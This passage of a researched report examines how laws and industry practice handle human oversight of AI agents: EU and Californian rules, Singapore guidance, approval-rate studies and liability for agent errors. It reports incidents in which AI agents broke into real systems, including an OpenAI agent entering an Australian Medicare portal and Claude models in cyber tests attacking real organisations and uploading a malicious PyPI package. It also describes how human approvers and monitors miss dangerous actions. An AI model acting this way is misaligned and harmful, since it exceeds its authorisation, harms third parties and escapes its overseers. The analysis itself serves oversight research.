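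General-purpose agents complicate this because their developers may not have intended them for high-risk uses. Under Article 25, a company that uses an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. It must then meet the design requirements, though it may have little power to redesign the agent.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that legislators wanted the necessary standards and support measures to be ready first.

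### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 is mainly about design, so it falls on the provider, which is usually the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
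- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list requires much more than the off switch that satisfies Article 8(5bis) of the road convention. It covers information and authority, and supports competence by requiring a system that a suitable person can understand. It does not mention time, so a stop button could satisfy it even if nobody could press the button soon enough. A regulator could still object that such oversight is not "effective", as the first paragraph of the article containing the list requires, but the company would have to work out for itself how much time is enough.

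The article's stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues wanted lawmakers to specify the human's role in this way. Nothing in the text suggests that the EU wanted an overseer to have someone to blame.

Article 14 requires human approval only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A second check may be impractical in an emergency, but a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest. For every other high-risk use, the article does not specify whether people must approve, monitor or review what the system does.

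### Article 26: people who can do the job

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

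The article does not define "support", which could include enough time and enough colleagues. It also preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the provider's instructions require the deployer to check every rejection, the deployer has to do so. If they require only "appropriate human review", the deployer decides how many decisions one person handles and how quickly.

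McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said who the human overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. The first complaint is mostly fair. The Act sets no job title, qualification or workload limit for overseers, and McClune describes companies that rehire former staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. The second goes too far, since the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that break these duties. But an authority can easily show that a company appointed nobody, and would find it much harder to show that a trained and properly appointed overseer had too little time.

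Both articles place their duties on organisations, and neither penalises an employee who misses an error. Traffic law, by contrast, holds the person at the controls responsible first. An overseer therefore faces less legal risk than a Level 2 driver, though their employer could still discipline them, and other laws determine who compensates a victim.

### When human involvement counts as real

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

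A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a human is really involved before the decision is made.

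Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern. If one click by an employee were enough, any company could easily avoid the rule. Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 require oversight to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023. Uber said its staff had been involved in deactivating several drivers' accounts, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic.

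### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

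The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. The judges also worried that consumers would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacked the information to do so.

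The judges asked how far SCHUFA's calculation, which was plainly automated, determined the loan decision. They did not examine what any loan officer did. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because staff followed the scores almost every time. That is close to the ruling's practical effect, but the legal test is how much influence the software had, and the ruling does not specify how much work a human must do to make a decision their own. This leaves open the case of a careful loan officer who checks every file and still agrees with a good score 98% of the time. From the outcomes alone, that officer would look just like a colleague who never opens a file.

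The reasoning matters for agents because they often do the preparatory work for a human decision. Suppose the recruitment agent ranks all 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20. A human makes every job offer, but the agent has arguably rejected the other 980 people by itself. Article 22 would probably still apply even if the ranking were called a recommendation.

### Two Californian rules

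California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health plans and insurers use AI when they assess whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, must decide whether the treatment is necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

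This law is more specific than the AI Act about both competence and information. It also deliberately leaves software free to approve care. A mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient untreated, so the law concentrates expensive human review on preventing mistaken denials.

The statute does not say how long a review should take. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case while rejecting claims with the help of an automated system. Nobody could consider a clinical history in that time, so a doctor who worked that fast would almost certainly break the new law. However, a regulator would need time records to prove it. State regulators can penalise the plan or insurer, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the rule commits a crime. The new law adds no separate penalty for the reviewing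 doctor.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, come closer to answering the question that SCHUFA left open. They cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. A human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules on automated decisions do not apply if the reviewer meets this standard. Otherwise, the business must notify people in advance and often let them opt out. Like Article 22, the regulations give companies a reason to make the reviewer's role real, but they specify what the reviewer must do rather than considering how often decisions follow the software's output.

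### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has written guidance specifically for AI agents. A government press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), announced the first version in January. The revised version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends practices but creates no penalties.

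The framework describes four degrees of human involvement. At one end, a person approves everything the agent does. Further along, the agent needs consent for significant steps, then only for critical steps or failures. At the other end it needs none, though someone may audit its actions later. The framework accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent work "becomes impractical at scale", so it concentrates on where to put approval gates. It suggests them for:

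- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

It also advises companies on how an agent should request approval. The approver should see a short explanation and the risk involved, not a long log. If the agent proposes a complicated plan, letting the person edit it may be better than only letting them accept or refuse it. This would bring what Chiodo and colleagues call endpoint action closer to involved interaction. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

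IMDA recommends that companies track how often the people approving an agent's actions reject or change them, since a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. It also recommends tracking how quickly they respond, since very short times may indicate fatigue or too much trust. A low rejection rate can also mean that the agent is good, so it is a reason to investigate, not proof of a problem. No other rule discussed here includes measuring how long a person takes to respond.

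In one of the framework's case studies, a single approval can cover many later actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files without permission. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a type of command can be permanent within a project. A developer who approves a command in March may therefore have approved hundreds of similar ones by June without seeing them. This saves developers from repeatedly approving similar commands, and CodeBuddy requests permission again if a later command looks suspicious. But for the commands that run without a new request, the developer has approved only the type of command, and the software did not flag the specific command as suspicious.

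The framework holds the organisations that deploy agents and "the humans who oversee them" accountable for what the agents do. It recommends that companies define everyone's responsibilities, including those of senior managers who decide what agents may do. In another case study, from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, a "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring appropriate oversight, while the staff who use the agent's draft reports check them for accuracy. This gives the earlier and broader duty to someone with more control. But the framework does not require this division, and a company could follow much of the guidance while holding its most junior approver accountable for an agent's mistakes.

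### A code addressed to the model

Most of the rules above try to make people capable of stopping an agent, but a stop button is of little use if the agent works around it. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* covers how the AI model should respond to those people. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Microsoft published the draft on 14 September 2026 to set limits on the behaviour of the models it develops itself. The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

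THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task if it can only finish by getting around the rules. At a company that uses such a model, this would protect the overseer's authority but would not make the overseer well informed, skilled or quick enough to use it.

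The code is voluntary, and Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication. Nobody can fine a model for breaking the code, but Microsoft can retrain or withdraw it. The code's effect therefore depends on whether training produces the behaviour it describes and whether Microsoft acts when training does not.

### The rules compared

The table shows what each text secures on paper.

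| Rule | Who must act | When the human acts | Conditions secured | Who faces a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | During use; before, for remote biometric matches | Information, authority, part of competence | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Mostly the deployer's choice, within the provider's instructions | Competence, authority | Deployer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation responsible for the decision | Before, to avoid the ban; afterwards on request, under some exceptions | Authority; the 2018 guidelines add information and competence | That organisation |
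| California, SB 1120 | Insurer, through a licensed clinician | Before care is denied, delayed or changed | Information, competence, authority | Insurer |
| California privacy regulations | Business | Before, to avoid the rules on automated decisions | Information, competence, authority | Business |
| Singapore framework | Deployer | Before, at approval gates; during; afterwards, in audits | All four in part; time only through audits | Nobody |
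| Microsoft's draft code | The model | Whenever a person intervenes | Authority | Nobody |

The binding rules set no minimum time for human review and do not require the deployer to set one, and time is the condition that costs a deployer most to provide. Legislators have a reasonable excuse for not setting a single minimum for every task, since ten seconds may be plenty for checking a meeting invitation but far too short for a cancer patient's file.

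### How much the deployer chooses

The AI Act would let the company with the recruitment agent use approval, monitoring, or monitoring combined with review, unless the provider's instructions were more specific. Review alone would be harder to defend, because people must also be able to interrupt the system. The GDPR narrows the choice, because each rejection is still fully automated if a recruiter only watches the agent or checks a sample of its work. In that case, the company must either qualify for an exception in Article 22 or involve a person properly in each decision.

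That second limit does not apply when an agent's actions do not significantly affect an identifiable individual. Neither the AI Act's oversight articles nor Article 22 will usually require human involvement when an agent reorders stock, edits software or pays a corporate supplier. A company that adds an approval step to such an agent does so for its own reasons, or because a contract, an insurer or another law requires it.

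There is a good case for leaving deployers some freedom, because they know which mistakes are serious and which they can reverse. Tencent's users, for example, can allow routine edits in a prototype while requiring consent for any action on a live system. But deployers also pay for the staff who give approval, and they can require approval without paying for enough of them.

If the recruitment company required approval of all 1,000 decisions but assigned them to one recruiter working an eight-hour day, she would have under 29 seconds for each. She might be well trained, understand the agent and have full authority to overrule it. The company could then show that a qualified person had approved every rejection, and Article 26 sets no minimum review time or maximum workload. An authority could argue that she lacked the necessary support, and a rejected applicant could argue under Article 22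 that her involvement was only symbolic. Both would need evidence of how she worked, and the company would hold most of it.

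## Whether human approvers catch an agent's errors

The recruiter with under 29 seconds for each application would still be a useful safeguard if people could spot an agent's mistakes that quickly. The best evidence on whether they can comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. These agents often ask users for permission, and their makers can count the answers. Most of the published figures come from the AI company Anthropic and concern its own coding agent, Claude Code.

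### One request for approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

If the agent had to ask first, and its request showed only the delete command and the job's ID number, the user would not learn who owned the job or that the agent had guessed which one to delete. The user could refuse and would have no deadline, because the agent waits for an answer. A supervising driver has to notice a failure and act in time, but this user's main difficulty would be noticing it.

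Checking who owns the job might take the user a minute, while approving the deletion takes a second. If they refuse, the agent sits idle until they explain what they want, which wastes their time if the job number was right. If they approve a wrong deletion, a colleague could permanently lose days of computation. Editing a file in the user's own project is much less risky, because programmers usually keep earlier versions.

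This user has the authority and time to catch the mistake but has poor information. If the request named the job's owner and marked the match as a guess, almost anyone would notice the mistake, so the wording of the request may matter more than the user's skill.

### How often users approve

Anthropic reported in the same article that users accepted 93% of permission requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so they do not prove that people have become less careful. Developers may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

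Many users arrange to see fewer requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that users still see, and a harmful command may run without a request.

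Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study that jc-aiwiki summarises, found that newcomers approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent about 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the work it does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

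These users seem to be moving from approval to monitoring. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, cautions that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. Some of the increase may therefore come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

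### What an approval rate cannot show

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether a user is checking an agent's requests, just as the loan officer's 98% rate of agreement with a credit score didn't show whether the officer was checking the scores. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and two developers each refuse 30, for an approval rate of 97%. The first developer refuses all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, while the second refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all the dangerous ones.

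To tell these developers apart, their employer would need to know which requests were dangerous and how each developer answered them. It would also help to know how long they took to answer, whether they opened the relevant files, and how many of their refusals were mistaken. Ordinary logs record the answers but not which requests should have been refused. To find that out, someone has to review a sample of the approved requests, or plant dangerous ones and count how many are approved.

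Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. According to its usage data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. People evidently push back when they can judge what they are shown. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language, while a permission request may contain one line of code. However, users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure errors caught. The 3% may also be low because most individual commands are routine.

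### Ben Green's review and later research

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight and found two main flaws. The policies expected people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggested that people generally could not. The policies also gave a false sense of security, which made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to escape accountability.

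Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. It also requires the organisation to measure how well human oversight works, which most of the rules for AI agents do not.

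Green was writing mainly about software that advises officials, such as tools that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Later research covers more kinds of task, and its results are more mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

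The gains suggest that Green's first criticism does not always hold. But the losses are worrying for approval gates, because a person who is worse than the agent at a task may reject good work as well as miss bad work. An approver is probably most useful when they know something the agent does not. For example, the user who said "cancel my job" knew which job they meant, which the agent could not learn by getting better at programming.

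Gaube and colleagues distinguish catching a system's errors from the harder job of correcting the system when it is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. This distinction may help explain the mixed results.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic provided a direct measurement for coding agents in August 2026. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

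The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. When Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a separate AI check reviews the agent's actions, the check blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

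Human approval and the automated check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, a lower share than they caught overall, so their approval added less protection than their overall catch rate would suggest. The 5% figure is uncertain because it is based on only six catches.

Testers also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Vigilance research would predict a decline like this when nearly every request is harmless. The drop may also have occurred because testers who got through more than 50 requests were quicker and less careful to begin with.

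With more than a thousand participants, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The bigger doubt is whether the participants behaved like ordinary users. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the agent deleted a file, so developers might take more care at work. But the participants also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. A plausible-looking mistake, such as deleting the wrong person's job, might be harder to catch.

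Anthropic published the results while making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the human testers scoring poorly. It did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. A full comparison would need that figure too, because a person who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often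 such harm occurs in ordinary ones.

The largest improvement in these results came from adding a second AI system, not from helping people review better. In auto mode, the agent may still ask the user for permission after the automated check blocks an action, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A person who sees a few suspicious requests should be more alert than one who sees hundreds of routine ones, but Anthropic reported no test of this.

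Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier article, it acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who was already checking every action carefully. The 13.6% figure is strong evidence against relying on a stream of routine approvals, but much weaker evidence against having an engineer spend ten minutes reviewing a command that could erase a customer database.

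### Four hundred actions a day

Careful review also takes time, and the amount grows with the number of agents. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day that need approval, and a person spends 20 seconds on each. Review then takes about 2.2 hours a day. If the company adds four similar agents, it takes about 11 hours.

| Arrangement | Actions reviewed | Time for each | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
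| One agent, every action | 400 | 20 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Five agents, every action | 2,000 | 20 seconds | 11.1 hours |
| Five agents, squeezed into one working day | 2,000 | 14.4 seconds | 8 hours |
| Five agents, only the 2% that a filter selects | 40 | 2 minutes | 1.3 hours |

One person cannot review all five agents' actions at the original pace, and even at 14.4 seconds per action, the reviewer would have no time for breaks or other work. Filtering gives the reviewer six times as long for each decision and reduces the total review time. But the reviewer never sees the other 1,960 actions, so the company relies on the filter to find the dangerous ones.

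The length of tasks agents can do has also grown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The maximum length was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

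Suppose an agent made 400 requests during a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours. If each approval took 20 seconds, a human would spend 2.2 hours on them, about 8% of the time needed to do the work. That attention, split into 20-second checks, might be enough to catch a command that deletes a database, but not to discover that the agent misunderstood the assignment on its third step and then took 397 reasonable-looking actions toward the wrong goal. To catch that kind of error, someone would need to review the plan at the start and the finished work.

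Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that measurements like METR's express a task's difficulty in human working time. These measurements rely on relatively tidy tasks, and a 50% success rate is too low for many real uses. METR's figure should therefore not be read as how long an agent can safely run alone. If an agent fails half its longest tasks, someone has to identify the failures. Zhu and Cai also caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

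Most everyday use involves much shorter stretches of work. In the February study that jc-aiwiki summarises, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only about one turn in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes in January 2026, though the equivalent cutoff the previous October was under 25 minutes. A user can often check a 45-second turn just by looking at the result. The workload problem is most serious for companies that run several agents for hours at a time.

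### The Medicare portal

AI companies also run agents in training and tests, where there may be no one approving individual actions. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

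| Date | Who learned what | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal; the timeline mentions nobody watching | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

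OpenAI found the breach by going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It could then tell much of what the agent had done, and its email said the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that it did not access individuals' medical records.

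Services Australia learned of the break-in from an email OpenAI sent to an address for security tips from the public. The email sat there for almost 36 hours until a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

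OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, and then about another month to tell the agency. Better monitoring could have sped up the discovery, but the later delay was a failure to report what people at the company already knew.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic had similar incidents during tests of its models' hacking skills. Claude models had to break into fictional targets and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew the connection was open.

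Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified Irregular and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed and the company found only in August. The runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which the models alternated between reasoning and actions without any human turns. The people responsible for the tests had the authority and plenty of time to stop them. But they did not correctly understand how the network was set up, and they were not following the runs closely enough to find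 out. Anthropic accepted that monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A human approver might well have stopped the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It needed an email address to register an account, and it first tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realized from these efforts that this was no longer just a test. However, an approver who had also been told that the network was sealed might have thought the registry was part of the exercise. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, so a review the next morning would have been too late.

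People can also misread a record that they have plenty of time to study. In July Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. In September, after a closer analysis, Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It judged instead that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

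Anthropic widened its search for further cases to about 481 million transcripts. At 20 seconds each, a person would need roughly 2.7 million hours to review them. The company instead used an automated scan for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged.

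## Who pays when a supervised AI agent causes harm

Someone may already have lost money by the time a review finds an agent's mistake. Suppose an events company uses an AI agent to tidy its online storage, and the agent needs approval before deleting anything. Marta, an employee, glances at a request to delete "312 duplicate files, 18 GB" and approves it.

Three of the files are not duplicates. They contain the only copies of pictures that Daniel, a freelance photographer, took at a conference. The agent compared the files' names but not their contents, and the summary didn't mention this. To save on storage, the company had switched off a setting that keeps deleted files for 30 days. Daniel has to refund his client €20,000. The client hired him and told him where to upload the pictures, so he has no contract with Marta, her employer or the agent's developer.

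### The employee who approved the deletion

In common-law countries such as England and Singapore, Daniel's most obvious claim is for negligence. He must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. Courts are cautious about claims for purely financial loss and may treat lost data as that kind of loss, so a claim against Marta could fail before the court considers how carefully she worked.

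If the claim got further, the court would ask what a reasonable person in Marta's position would have done. She had the authority to refuse and faced no deadline, but her information was poor. Opening all 312 files at 12 seconds each would have taken about an hour. *Acting with AI* (2026), which applies existing law on civil wrongs to agents, makes a user's liability depend on whether the user controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent used. Marta knowingly approved the removal of duplicates, but not the matching of files by name.

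Silva Urdaneta's fault test, which Legal Theory Blog summarises, leads to a similar result. Fault depends on whether the operator had a real capacity to control the process and whether she used it. Records count only as evidence of this, so a log with Marta's name beside the deletion does not show that she was at fault. The result might change if a colleague had warned her the week before that the agent confused files with similar names.

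The test also requires causation. Suppose a court decided that Marta should have opened ten files at random. Three of the 312 files were wrong, so her sample would have included at least one of them only about 9.3% of the time. Under the usual common-law rule, Daniel must show that proper care would more likely than not have saved his pictures, so he would recover nothing from her. Silva Urdaneta also allows for the loss-of-chance doctrine, which French and Spanish courts use. Under it, Daniel could claim the value of the chance he lost, 9.3% of €20,000, or about €1,900.

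### The company that deployed the agent

Daniel would rather sue the company than Marta, because it probably has money or insurance. But the company is liable as her employer only if Marta did something wrong. If the summary misled her and she was not at fault, this claim fails. The claim is therefore weaker when an approver has less control.

Daniel could argue that the company should be liable for the agent's actions as it would be for an employee's. The traditional test for that liability is whether the employer controls how the work is done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a deployer that can configure, constrain and terminate its agent probably meets that test. Courts would still have to extend the doctrine, because software is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong.

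The security expert Bruce Schneier supports this result in *AI and Liability* (2026). He argues that companies should answer for AI agents as they do for human staff, since otherwise they could escape responsibility for mistakes by replacing people with software. His example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Daniel's case differs because he had no dealings with the events company, whereas the airline's customer had relied on what its chatbot told him.

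Silva Urdaneta finds that outcomes may also differ materially between Spain and France because of their rules on employers' liability and evidence. In France, an employee who stays within the limits of the job is generally not personally liable to outsiders, and the employer cannot avoid liability by proving that it took proper care. In Spain, Daniel could sue Marta as well, and the employer could, at least in theory, avoid liability by proving that it took proper care.

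Daniel's best claim is probably that the company itself was careless. It switched off the 30-day recovery and decided how many requests Marta would handle and what training she would get. He can prove this without showing that Marta did anything wrong. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* recommends this emphasis, arguing that the law should put less weight on whether a human is nominally in the loop and more on who delegated authority to the system.

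The EU AI Act would help Daniel only a little, because its oversight articles cover high-risk systems and tidying storage is not a high-risk use. Silva Urdaneta thinks those articles may be relevant to how much care a civil court should expect, but does not treat every breach as a reason for liability.

### The developer that designed the summary

The developer chose to match files by name and decided what the approver would see, but a negligence claim against it may still fail. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports on discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, who considered an invented case in which a personal assistant agent hacks a cloud provider while its user is asleep. They generally agreed that harm to outsiders was foreseeable, but were less sure that the agent's provider had a close enough relationship with those outsiders to owe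 them a duty of care, because that duty could extend to the whole world. A court could raise the same doubt about Daniel.

An agent's unpredictability doesn't necessarily prevent liability. The group observed that a defendant generally needs to have been able to foresee only the type of harm, not the exact way it would happen. Anyone who sells software that deletes files can foresee that somebody will lose files they need, even if nobody predicted this particular mix-up.

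Proof is harder because Daniel has to find out how the agent matched the files, and the developer has the code. He also has to separate the developer's contribution from the effects of the company's settings and Marta's approval. Some members of the Singapore group thought courts could handle this with ordinary rules on shared fault, while others thought the difficulties of proof were "in a league of their own".

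### Htin's standard of care for oversight

The lawyer Nanda Min Htin has proposed a clearer standard in the Digest of Harvard's Journal of Law & Technology. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts from the Hand formula, which American courts often use to define reasonable care. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

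**B < P × L**

Htin complains that nobody has defined *B* for a human overseer. If a hospital buys software because it can find tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify its findings by eye, however hard they try. Courts may then infer from the accident that someone must have been careless.

The formula is more useful for comparing the precautions different people could take. Suppose Marta's agent makes 1,000 similar requests a year, one of them causes a €20,000 loss like Daniel's, and her time costs €30 an hour. The costs of the last two precautions are also invented.

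| Precaution | Who takes it | Cost per year | Loss prevented per year | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open every file | Marta | €31,000 | €20,000 | No |
| Open ten files at random | Marta | €1,000 | €1,900 | Yes |
| Keep deleted files for 30 days | Company | €500 | €15,000 | Yes |
| Compare contents as well as names | Developer | €2,000 | Nearly €20,000 | Yes |

On these figures, Marta should have made a quick check, but it would have prevented less than a tenth of the loss. If the developer fixed the comparison, she would have almost no errors left to find, and the check would no longer be worth making. What counts as reasonable care by the approver therefore depends on what everyone else has done.

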